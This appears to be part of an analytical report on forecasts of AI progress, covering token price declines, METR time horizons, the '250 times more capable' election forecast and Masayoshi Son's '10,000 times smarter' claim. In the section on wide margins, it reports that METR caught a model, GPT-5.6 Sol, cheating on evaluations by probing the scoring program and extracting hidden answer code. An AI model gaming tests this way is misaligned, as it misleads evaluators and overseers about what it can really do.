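Zhu's data don't show whether completing a task became cheaper. The first version of the paper, in August 2026, included a result on this, but Zhu withdrew that result in November. It relied on token counts from a single measurement that summer, which Zhu had applied to every earlier month. One version of the per-task index is compatible with anything from a 46% yearly fall to a fourfold rise. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate, so they neither confirm nor contradict the factor of 13.

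*Razavi-Bench* suggests how both sides could be right. The cost of reaching a given score on its circuit problems fell sharply. But on questions that both older and recent models could answer, the median correct answer became only 25% cheaper, from 5.2 cents to 3.9. Within each question, the cost of a correct answer rose, because answers lengthened faster than token prices fell. The savings came from cheap models that had learned to answer correctly, so customers had to switch to those models to benefit.

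Some customers do switch to less capable models. According to figures from the corporate spending platform Ramp, reported by Fortune (2026), the price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from a peak of $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 by September. Frontier models' share of their usage fell from 53% in early August to 45% in September, so part of the saving came from buying less capable AI.

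| What the price buys | Period | Times cheaper per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens from a model that matches GPT-3.5 | 2022–2024 | 19 | PYMNTS |
| Tokens from a model with a fixed score | 2023–2025 | 50 (median) | Epoch AI |
| A benchmark run with a fixed score | 2024–2025 | 5 to 10 | *The Price of Progress* |
| An answer at a fixed level of performance | since 2023 | 13 | Epoch AI |
| Tokens at constant capability, whole market | 2025–2026 | 1.7 | Zhu |

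A tenfold fall in price each year is a fair summary of the evidence for customers who shop around, but it is much too large an estimate for those who stay with the same model.

### When cheaper AI is more capable AI

A tenfold fall in price doesn't by itself change what a model can do. A model that can't prove a theorem at $10 an attempt still can't prove it at $1. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calculates that if the computing cost of a fixed workload falls at least fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost less than $1,000 in ten years. That would be a millionfold gain at the pace of Huang's forecast, with no change in what the AI can do.

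Lower prices do raise capability when customers spend the savings on more attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task in one attempt, ten attempts for the price of one raise the chance of at least one success to 65%. A 1% chance rises to just under 10%, and a zero chance stays at zero. The customer also needs a way to recognise the right answer, such as a test suite for a program.

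Real attempts aren't independent. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) points out that a model which misreads a task tends to misread it again. Suppose a model always misreads half of its tasks and solves the others 20% of the time. It still succeeds on 10% of first attempts, but ten attempts now solve only 45% of tasks, and no number of attempts can solve more than half.

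Customers can also buy longer reasoning. On o1's chart, ten times more inference compute raised the share of problems solved from about 20% to 50%, so a tenfold price cut would let the model solve 2.5 times as many problems on the same budget. If it started at 80%, the same cut would let it solve only 1.2 times as many. If prices fall tenfold every year, a fixed budget buys ten times more compute each year, but under the logarithm rule this adds only the same amount of intelligence each time.

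Higher spending accounts for more of the recent progress on some tasks than on others. *The Price of Progress* found that performance on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast at a fixed cost per run as it did overall. Spending mattered much less in mathematics and software repair.

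## "250 times more capable by the 2028 election": the length of tasks AI can complete

A forecast circulating by June 2026 appears to be based on the length of the tasks AI can complete, rather than on the compute and money needed to build and run it. In *MyNotes:Doubling Growth*, the blogger Guhlin quoted an article which predicted that leading models would be "250 times more capable than those of today" when Americans next elect a president. The article said two independent studies had found that capabilities had doubled about every four months since 2024, and that the pace was rising. Guhlin labels the article only as "source" and names neither its author nor the studies.

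One of the studies is almost certainly METR's work on time horizons, the best-known source of doubling times like this. The other may be the UK AI Security Institute's research on hacking tasks. PulseAugur's *Frontier models double reliability every 4.7 months, pushing benchmark limits* seems to summarise that research, but it wrongly describes reliability as doubling. The quantity that doubles is the length of the tasks a model completes at a fixed level of reliability.

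If those are the two studies, neither measured capability in general. Other writers have also described narrower results as growth in capability. IEEE Spectrum's *Large Language Models Are Improving Exponentially* reported METR's first result as a doubling of models' "capabilities" every seven months, though it added that this was by a metric METR had devised. Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, writes that capabilities double every 3 months, but the figures he quotes from METR's chart grow 8- to 10-fold a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 to 4 months.

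### How METR measures task length

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon. Its tasks came from three collections. The first supplied the shortest tasks, 66 single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. HCAST supplied longer tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and RE-Bench supplied seven open-ended research problems, such as making a program run faster on a GPU.

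METR then needs to know how long each task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organization hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models, and asks them to work quickly. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person finishes in an hour and another in four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses an expert's estimate.

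Each model gets six attempts at every task, within a limit on tokens and time. METR's staff review suspicious runs for cheating and then fit a curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the fit as a logistic regression on the logarithm of task length, which is the same as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half. METR can estimate h without a task of exactly that length, but it needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails.

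Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against each frontier model's release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for models released between 2019 and early 2025.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. According to METR, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

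### The series up to November 2026

The first six rows below use rounded figures from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). GPT-5's horizon is shorter than the 214 minutes METR gave in January 2026, probably because METR corrected a statistical mistake in March.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
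| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

The last row comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the work week and for a doubling time of 3.6 months. (Both articles give the original chart's doubling time as four months, when it was seven.)

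Assuming a 40-hour work week, the horizon grew about 600-fold between GPT-4 and Astra, doubling every four and a half months. It has already passed the 38 hours that Ray's Law implied for August 2027, though on a different set of tasks.

### Recalculating the 250

The election on 7 November 2028 is 887 days, or just over 29 months, after Guhlin's post of 4 June 2026. Doubling every four months over that time gives a factor of about 156, not 250. Eight doublings give 256, but they take 32 months and would end in February 2029. The figure of 250 may come from counting from the spring, when Mythos Preview was new, or from rounding up to eight doublings.

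The table applies several published doubling times to the same 887 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave three, each for a different set of models. The last column starts from a horizon of 16 hours and assumes a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Multiple by the election | Resulting horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | METR, models since 2019 | 23 | 9 weeks |
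| 131 days | METR, models since 2023 | 110 | 11 months |
| 4 months | The quoted article | 156 | 15 months |
| 3.6 months | The Information, November 2026 | 270 | 2.2 years |
| 3 months | Bregman | 840 | 6.7 years |
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | 1,030 | 8 years |

So 250 was too high for the doubling time it was supposed to follow from, but the newest reported rate would give slightly more than 250. The number is reasonable as a forecast of METR's time horizon, and it is close to the middle of a very wide range, since METR's three fits differ by a factor of 45 over less than two and a half years.

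The article's other claim, that the pace is rising, has weaker support. Growth sped up in 2024, around when the first reasoning models appeared, and Epoch AI found the same change in two other measures, but a single increase doesn't show that growth is still accelerating. METR's fit to models since 2024 gave a doubling time of 89 days in January 2026, and the reported figure for November is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The two figures may cover different tasks and models, so they don't show a slowdown, but they hardly suggest that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

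### Will the growth stay exponential?

All of these projections extend a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) dispute that METR's data justify the line. In February 2026 they fitted an S-shaped curve to the same data, and their curve had already passed its inflection point, after which growth slows.

That is a strong claim, and one that later models can test. The standard S-shaped curve is the logistic,

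H = K / (1 + e^(−r(T − T0))),

where H is the horizon at date T, K is the ceiling, r is the speed of growth and T0 is the date of the inflection point. At T0 the exponential term is 1, so H is exactly K/2. If the horizon had passed that point by the end of 2025, it could never rise to more than twice its level at that time. GPT-5.2, released that December, had a horizon of about six hours, so the ceiling would be about 12 at most.

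In February 2026 METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, which is at that ceiling. But Mythos Preview followed at 16 hours or more, and then Astra at about 40 hours, so a logistic curve that levels off at 12 hours no longer fits these results.

Their more general doubt is harder to dismiss. METR replies to people who propose a logistic curve that it has seen no sign of slowing, and that the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to trust anyone's estimate of the ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

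METR also reports that an exponential fits much better than a linear or a hyperbolic trend (a hyperbolic trend speeds up until it reaches infinity at a finite date). That comparison used models up to March 2025. The exponential fit slightly less well on the larger task suite of January 2026. Fits that begin in 2019, 2023 and 2024 give doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days. If the horizon had grown at a constant rate since 2019, these would be roughly equal, so a single exponential is at best a rough summary of the record.

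Some people expect the line to bend upwards. Their reasoning, which Todd gives in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that a model that has learned to plan and correct its errors well enough for tasks of several weeks should also manage tasks of several months. This is plausible, because mistakes add up over a long task only if the model fails to notice and undo them, so a long task would be little harder than a short one for a model that reliably corrected its own mistakes.

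Others expect the trend to slow. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending. A developer can quite easily raise that share tenfold from 1%, but not from 30%. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so this slowdown hadn't shown up by November 2026. Kinniment, who works at METR, told IEEE Spectrum that the trends don't account for changes in how fast compute grows. Limited supplies of chips and power could well slow that growth before the election. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, isn't sure how long the trend will continue.

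### Patrick Wood's multiplier

The American writer and editor Patrick Wood tracks what he calls his AI capability multiplier. In a German version of his remarks on uncutnews.ch, he writes that it doubled every 3.3 months from January 2025 to 17 August 2026. He lowered his estimate of the doubling time to 3.1 months that August, and to 3.0 months after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

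If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.0 months, it doubles 12 times in three years and grows by a factor of 4,096. With a doubling time of 3.1 months the factor is about 3,100, and with 3.3 months it is about 1,900. Wood's two small adjustments therefore more than doubled the three-year figure. METR's doubling time of 196 days gives a factor of about 48 over the same period.

Wood doesn't say what his multiplier measures. His doubling times are close to METR's 89 days, so he may have started from task length, but he names no tasks, models or success rate. One of his reasons for the latest change is that METR's report contains the word "acceleration" 153 times, but a word count doesn't measure capability. The report's main estimate is of how much faster one company is improving its models than it used to. If Wood took "twice as fast" literally, he should have halved his doubling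 time. He reduced it from 3.1 months to 3.0, a change that nothing in the report supports.

Wood's multiplier can't turn out wrong, because he gives no unit or source of data. If he meant METR's 50% time horizon, growth of thousands of times in three years would be at the very top of the range of METR's fits, since doubling every 89 days gives about 5,000. But he would have to say that this is what he means.

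### What a longer horizon does to success rates

A horizon in hours has a true zero, so "250 times longer" is a meaningful ratio. Whether a model with twice the horizon is twice as capable depends on how its success rate changes, which we can calculate from METR's curve.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's estimates for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and only 27 minutes at 80%. The first is 10.7 times the second. At 80% the term (t/h)^β in the formula must equal one quarter, so

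β = ln 4 / ln 10.7 ≈ 0.58.

This is a shallow curve. If Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing a task, a model with the same β would have a 60% chance with twice the horizon and a 96% chance with 250 times the horizon.

The gain is larger for longer tasks. On a task 250 times as long as the older model's horizon, that model would succeed about 4% of the time and the newer one 50%, or 13 times as often. For still longer tasks, the ratio approaches 250^0.58, or about 25. A 250-fold increase in horizon would therefore give between 1 and 25 times as many successes, depending on the task. A steeper curve would raise the upper limit, to 250 if β were 1.

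The choice of success rate also affects which model looks better. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, but at 80% it was about level with older models. Todd found that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% and on it, or slightly below, at 80%. METR says the two trends are very similar over longer periods, so the choice should matter less when calculating a multiple over several years than when comparing two models. It matters a great deal to anyone deciding which tasks they can hand over to an AI.

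METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. If faulty scoring rejected correct answers on 2% of the tasks, no model could reach 99%, however good it was.

A model with a 50% success rate can have a much higher or lower chance of completing any particular task. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts could therefore raise its success rate to at most about two thirds.

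### A task of 4,000 hours

Multiplying a 16-hour horizon by 250 gives 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work. The starting point is uncertain, because METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on the task suite it was using then. Todd estimated from Anthropic's capability index that Mythos Preview's horizon was around 40 hours. Multiplying that by 250 gives 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work.

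Starting from Astra avoids some of this uncertainty. If its horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, doubling every four months would bring the best model's horizon to about 3,700 hours by the election. Doubling every 3.6 months would bring it to about 6,100 hours, and METR's long-run rate would bring it to about 670 hours.

A horizon of 4,000 hours would be hard to check. METR would have to pay skilled people to spend two years on a single task, and at $100 an hour each attempt would cost $400,000. Those people would need to start almost immediately to finish by the election. METR could use estimates instead, as it already does for many long tasks, but then the result would depend on how well experts guess the length of projects that nobody has done.

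There may also be few suitable tasks. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that can't easily be divided, so solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new problem. Most two-year projects combine work like that with jobs that a manager could give to several people, so their length as a single task isn't well defined.

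### Wide margins at the top of the scale

The shortage of long tasks already affects the results. According to Todd, the longest task in the suite that METR used for Opus 4.6 took 30 hours. When a model completes most of the hardest tasks, METR has little evidence of where it would start to fail.

Lee notes that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, that range spans 15 months of progress. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". Lee concludes that the apparent speed-up in early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact.

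Cheating adds to the uncertainty. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same testing software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the scoring program would test. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated the model's horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

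Counting a cheating run as a failure gives the lowest figure, which may be too low because the model might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the highest, but credits the model with work it didn't do. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, equal to about a year and a half of progress if the figure doubles every four months. A forecaster who counted cheating as failure in an earlier measurement and as success in a later one could find a 25-fold gain in a model that hasn't changed.

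### The people behind the hours

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also argues that METR's timings of humans come from a very small and unrepresentative group, largely its own peers. METR describes the people it hires as skilled professionals, but agrees that its timings probably exaggerate how long a task takes, because these people are like new employees who have never seen the project. Someone who works on it every day would be much faster.

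Errors in METR's task times matter less for a multiple than for a horizon. If all the times were too long by a factor of three, the ratio between any two horizons would be unaffected. The ratio changes only if the error varies with the length of the task.

The ratio between newcomers' and insiders' times may well vary with the length of the task. Suppose a newcomer needs an hour to get used to any project. A task that takes an insider half an hour would take the newcomer an hour and a half, three times as long, but a 40-hour task would take 41 hours. A model that advanced from the first task to the second would appear to have improved 27-fold measured by the newcomer's times, but 80-fold measured by the insider's. In that case METR's method would understate growth. It could instead overstate growth if newcomers lose more time on larger projects.

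### Work that is harder to score

Witkin's other main objection is that the tasks are unrealistic, and METR largely accepts it. A computer can score every task. None involves working or competing with other people, few require a model to conserve resources, and mistakes have lasting consequences in very few of them. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the models' work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

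Horizons also differ by type of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other fields, including driving a car and operating a computer through its screen, and found similar exponential trends from very different starting points. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A model with a 16-hour horizon in programming could therefore have a horizon of less than ten minutes in another field, and a 250-fold gain in one field doesn't establish how large the gain would be in another.

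The November 2026 update included tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also fell short of people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers train models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, so developers have had less opportunity to improve how models do this kind of work.

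Some of the best evidence from real jobs comes from *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often coding agents completed OpenAI researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

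Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these data, and similar figures from Google, with what METR's chart would predict. He calculates that models at OpenAI reach an 80% success rate on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. The task length predicted from benchmarks is 33 times as long. For Google, he finds a task length of nine minutes, and the prediction is 41 times as long. He notes that people who know a project may be up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. This could explain most of the gap, but the predictions would still be three or four times as long as the task lengths he finds.

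He also argues that the gap is growing, and OpenAI's figures give some support for this. If we assign each group of tasks the geometric mean of its range's endpoints (2.8 and 5.7 hours), we can draw a METR-style curve through the two success rates for each month. The 50% horizon is then about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

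This calculation is very rough. Each curve is drawn through only two points, so we can't check how well it fits. The 80% figures are also far below the length of the shortest tasks used here. Researchers may also have given agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. But if both rates continued for the 887 days of the original forecast, the horizon for OpenAI's own research tasks would grow about 55 times at a 50% success rate and only about three times at 80%.

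## Masayoshi Son's "10,000 times smarter than humans": scales without a zero

Since 2024, Masayoshi Son has repeatedly predicted artificial superintelligence (ASI) that is 10,000 times smarter than humans. Task length is measured in hours, so people can check whether it has grown 250-fold, but Son's forecast has no unit, and reports of his speeches mention no test or quantity that could settle whether he is right. The only scale he used was IQ, in 2017, and IQ can't support a claim of this kind.

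### From an IQ of 10,000 to 10,000 times smarter

At a telecoms conference in Barcelona in February 2017, Son predicted that computers would have an IQ of 10,000 within 30 years, compared with 100 for the average human. Fortune's *SoftBank Predicts Big Things for ARM's Internet of Things Business* (2017) gives both numbers, and The Japan Times (2017) also reports 10,000, for a single chip. But another Fortune article from the same day reports that Son predicted an IQ "equal to 1,000 times the average human", which would be 100,000. That is almost certainly a slip, since 10,000 is 100 times the average. Son repeated the 10,000 figure in Riyadh that October, when he put a genius's IQ at 200 (Liao, 2017, *AI Will Have IQ of 10,000 in About 30 Years*).

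Son reasoned from hardware. Total Telecom (2017) reports that he expected a processor to have more transistors than the brain has neurons by 2018, and 30 times more in 30 years. Thirtyfold growth in 30 years is a doubling about every six years, far slower than Moore's law, so the report may have that figure wrong. He assumed the brain has 30 billion neurons, though the usual estimate is about 86 billion. No formula converts a transistor count into an IQ. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors whichever model it runs, but the quality of its answers depends on the model.

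In October 2023, Son stopped using IQ and predicted that AI would be 10 times as intelligent as all of humanity by 2030 (Taylor, 2023, *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish*). In June 2024, he told SoftBank's shareholders that AI could be one to 10 times smarter than humans by 2030 and 10,000 times smarter by 2035 (AI News, 2024). In 2017, he had used 10,000 as an IQ score, which is 100 times the average. He was now using it as the multiple itself, so the claim was a hundred times larger and its deadline was 12 years earlier.

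To go from 10 times in 2030 to 10,000 times in 2035, AI would have to become about four times smarter each year, which is the rate Huang forecast for processing speed. Son wanted a number well above 10 because he thinks people wouldn't need to change how they live if AI were only slightly smarter than they are, according to *AI 10,000-times smarter than humans will be here in a decade* (Robson, 2024). He expects ASI to change much more because it would consist of many models communicating with each other like neurons in a brain. This doesn't explain why the number should be 10,000 rather than 1,000 or a million.

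The baseline is also unclear. Reuters' *SoftBank CEO talks up artificial super intelligence ambitions* (2024) reports that Son compared ASI with "human capabilities", while Daniel's *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth to create artificial* (2024) reports that he compared it with the most intelligent person on the planet. Republic World's *SoftBank's Son says artificial super intelligence to exist by 2035* reports that he compared it with a human brain in Riyadh in October 2024. The same month, Junichi Miyakawa, who runs the group's telecoms company, spoke of 10,000 times "the intelligence of humankind" (SoftBank, 2024).

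These baselines could differ enormously. If intelligence could be added up across people, 10 times all of humanity would be about 80 billion times one average person. Son's 2023 forecast would then be millions of times more ambitious than his 2024 one. He surely didn't intend that, but he didn't explain what he meant.

In June 2026 Son brought his public forecast forward, telling CNBC that superintelligence would arrive within two years, according to Quartz (2026). He also said that in 2024, when he publicly forecast ten years, he privately thought it would take four. His 2024 private estimate and his new forecast both give 2028, so his private estimate hadn't moved. His new evidence was that people at OpenAI had told him one model was designing a future model. He expects this to continue until human engineers can no longer keep up.

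Son's claim may have shrunk as the date came closer. In the same interview, he said that within two years AI would surpass people in 70% to 80% of fields of knowledge, and might be 10 times as capable as an ordinary person in those fields (陳, *「超級智慧」即將到來！孫正義：AI正在設計OpenAI下一代模型*). In 2024 he had used "10 times" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the stage before ASI. Later in the month of the interview, he asked shareholders for another 10 or 15 years to pursue ASI, The Next Web (2026) reported.

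### IQ is a rank

Psychologists set IQ scores by comparing people with each other. They give a test to a large sample and convert each person's rank into a score, so that the scores form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15:

IQ = 100 + 15z,

where z is the number of standard deviations above the average. Someone who does better than 84% of people scores 115, and someone who does better than 97.7% scores 130.

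With about 8.2 billion people alive, the top-ranked person would have an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the average. On a bell curve, about one person in 10^94,600 would score that high, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Even if a machine answered every question on the test correctly, psychologists would have no grounds for giving it a score of 10,000.

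Even within the normal range, a person with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70. Psychologists could just as well have chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. Son's machine would then score 66,500, or 133 times the average instead of 100 times.

Early tests for children did use a ratio. A child's IQ was mental age divided by actual age, times 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical 13-year-old scored 130. By this definition, a ten-year-old with an IQ of 10,000 would perform like a typical 1,000-year-old.

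### Elo ratings and odds

Chess ratings come closer to giving "10,000 times" a meaning. Arpad Elo, a physicist, designed the system so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. If one player's rating is d points higher, that player's odds of winning are

10^(d/400) to 1.

Counting a draw as half a win, a lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Odds of 10,000 to 1 therefore need a lead of 1,600 points.

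Elo ratings are an interval scale, so a player rated 2,800 isn't twice as good as one rated 1,400. The 1,400-point difference is meaningful, though, and corresponds to odds of about 3,200 to 1 in favor of the higher-rated player.

Magnus Carlsen's record rating is 2,882, so a program would need a rating of about 4,480 to be a 10,000 to 1 favorite against him at his peak. The strongest chess programs are rated around 3,600. Those ratings come mostly from games between programs, so they aren't strictly comparable with Carlsen's. Taken at face value, they give odds of about 60 to 1, far short of 10,000 to 1, even though the best humans have had little hope of beating computers at chess for many years.

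Odds of 10,000 to 1 are much easier to reach in a longer contest. A player who wins two games out of three has odds of 2 to 1 in a single game, but about 10,000 to 1 in a match of 117 games. Anyone who uses odds to say how much smarter AI is therefore has to specify the contest as well as the opponent.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI uses similar mathematics, with a benchmark in place of the opposing player. It assumes that a model's expected score p on a benchmark follows

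ln(p / (1 − p)) = s × (A − D),

where A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. When ability equals difficulty, the log-odds are zero and the model scores 50%.

Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, from a large collection of scores. The models don't all need to have been tested on the same benchmarks. If some were tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, their scores show how much harder the second is, so a newer model tested only on the hard one can be placed on the same scale.

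Adding the same number to every A and D leaves A − D unchanged, so the data can't determine where zero is. They can't determine the size of a point either, because doubling every A and D while halving every s also leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore has to fix the scores of two models, and only differences between scores are meaningful.

A gain of 10 points multiplies a model's odds of success on a benchmark by e^(10s), whether the model goes from 120 to 130 or from 150 to 160, but s varies by benchmark. If 10 points multiply the odds by 10 on one benchmark and by 100 on another, a 10,000-fold gain in odds takes 40 points on the first and 20 on the second.

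The table shows some of the models that held the highest score when they came out. The scores up to 2025 and their margins of error come from Epoch AI, and the score for GPT-6 Astra comes from a later edition of the index.

| Model | Released | ECI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 | 118.3 to 131.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9 to 143.8 |
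| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 143.9 to 148.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | not listed |

The best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, but not smoothly. It rose less than a point in the year after GPT-4, then almost 16 points in the ten months between Claude 3 Opus and o1. The early scores are also very uncertain. GPT-4's margin of error is 18 points wide, which is more than a year of progress at the recent rate.

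At 15 points a year, the 40 points in the first example would take less than three years and the 20 points about 16 months. So AI could easily become "10,000 times" better by 2035 in its odds on a particular benchmark. But that would be an improvement over an earlier AI, and Son compares AI with people. Epoch AI would need people's scores on the same benchmarks to make that comparison on the ECI.

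### One benchmark, three multiples

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation created it and released it in March 2026. After a rescoring in April, the best score from that first round was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% in September. Both models used the same standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. If we treat the score as a success rate, we can describe the improvement in three ways.

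| Measure | March 2026 | September 2026 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.50% | 62.7% | 125 times higher |
| Failure rate | 99.5% | 37.3% | 2.7 times lower |
| Odds of success | 1 to 199 | 1.7 to 1 | 334 times better |

All three are correct. The success rate gives a large multiple mainly because the first score was so close to zero, where a small change in the starting score greatly changes the multiple. Before the rescoring, the best score was 0.37%, by a different model. Measured from that score, the success rate rose 169-fold instead of 125-fold, although the two starting scores differ by only 0.13 percentage points.

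Odds treat success and failure symmetrically, so they don't depend on which one we count. They also fit the mathematics of Elo ratings and the ECI. A 334-fold improvement in the odds is equivalent to about 1,010 Elo points. Odds are probably the best of the three measures for comparing models on a single benchmark, but they too become very sensitive when scores are close to 100%.

Astra's results show how sensitive this measure is. On the same day, the foundation tested Astra with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view, and it scored 99.9%. Its odds of success rose from 1.7 to 1 to 999 to 1, about 594 times better. By this measure, changing the harness made more difference than six months of new models. Someone who compared Opus 4.6 on the standard harness with Astra on the second one could claim that AI had become 199,000 times better since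 March.

### When a benchmark runs out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it and their scores no longer tell them apart. Then a few errors in the questions or the scoring can matter more than differences between models. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that gets one wrong has about twice the odds of answering correctly as a model that gets two wrong, but that one-question difference could come from luck or a faulty answer key.

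A more basic difficulty for Son's claim is that people can solve every ARC-AGI-3 environment, according to the foundation. If their success rate is 100%, their odds of success are infinite, and no AI's odds can be 10,000 times better. A test on which people already score perfectly can show that AI has caught up with them, but not how far ahead it is.

Epoch AI can extend the ECI by adding harder benchmarks as old ones saturate. To measure something far above human ability, researchers would need problems that people can't solve but whose answers they can check. For example, anyone with a computer can check the factors of a very large number by multiplying them together. Many other kinds of work, such as designing a good economic policy, can't be checked this way. Miyakawa made a similar point in 2024, when he said that people would no longer be able to measure intelligence by known methods;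 if he is right, nobody will be able to confirm his company's number.

Contests between AI systems partly solve this problem, because they have no maximum score. Suppose one program beats the best humans with odds of 10 to 1, a second beats the first with the same odds, and so on. The fourth program would be 1,600 points above the humans. Elo's formula would then predict odds of 10,000 to 1, so nobody would need to play thousands of games against people to estimate them. The calculation assumes that rating gaps can be added together, which isn't true in rock, paper, scissors, where each choice beats one and loses to another.

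### Does intelligence have one dimension?

Critics of measuring intelligence with a single number argue that intelligence consists of many abilities that don't have to improve together. A pocket calculator multiplies thousands of times faster than a person but can't write a sentence, so whether it is "smarter" depends on how much multiplication counts. AI models' abilities are uneven too. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours on METR's tasks, yet it scored 0.50% on puzzles that people can solve. Son's estimate that AI will surpass people in 70% to 80% of fields also implies that no single number describes its ability in all of them.

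Defenders of a single number can reply that benchmark scores are strongly correlated. A model that does well in mathematics usually does well in programming and science questions too, much as people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. This is why the ECI can summarise dozens of benchmarks with one number per model. If the scores were unrelated, a model's index score would not help predict its result on another benchmark.

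The correlation among benchmark scores is real and useful, but it doesn't show that there is a single underlying ability. Children's height, vocabulary and running speed are also correlated between the ages of 5 and 15, because all three increase with age. Similarly, newer models are trained with more compute, better data and better methods than older ones, which could improve many separate abilities at once. Benchmarks also mostly cover work that a computer can score, so their correlation is little evidence about skills such as managing people.

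A pattern among AI models may not hold when we compare AI with people either. People who can write a good legal argument can nearly always tie their shoes, but we can't infer that a robot can tie shoes from its ability to write a legal argument.

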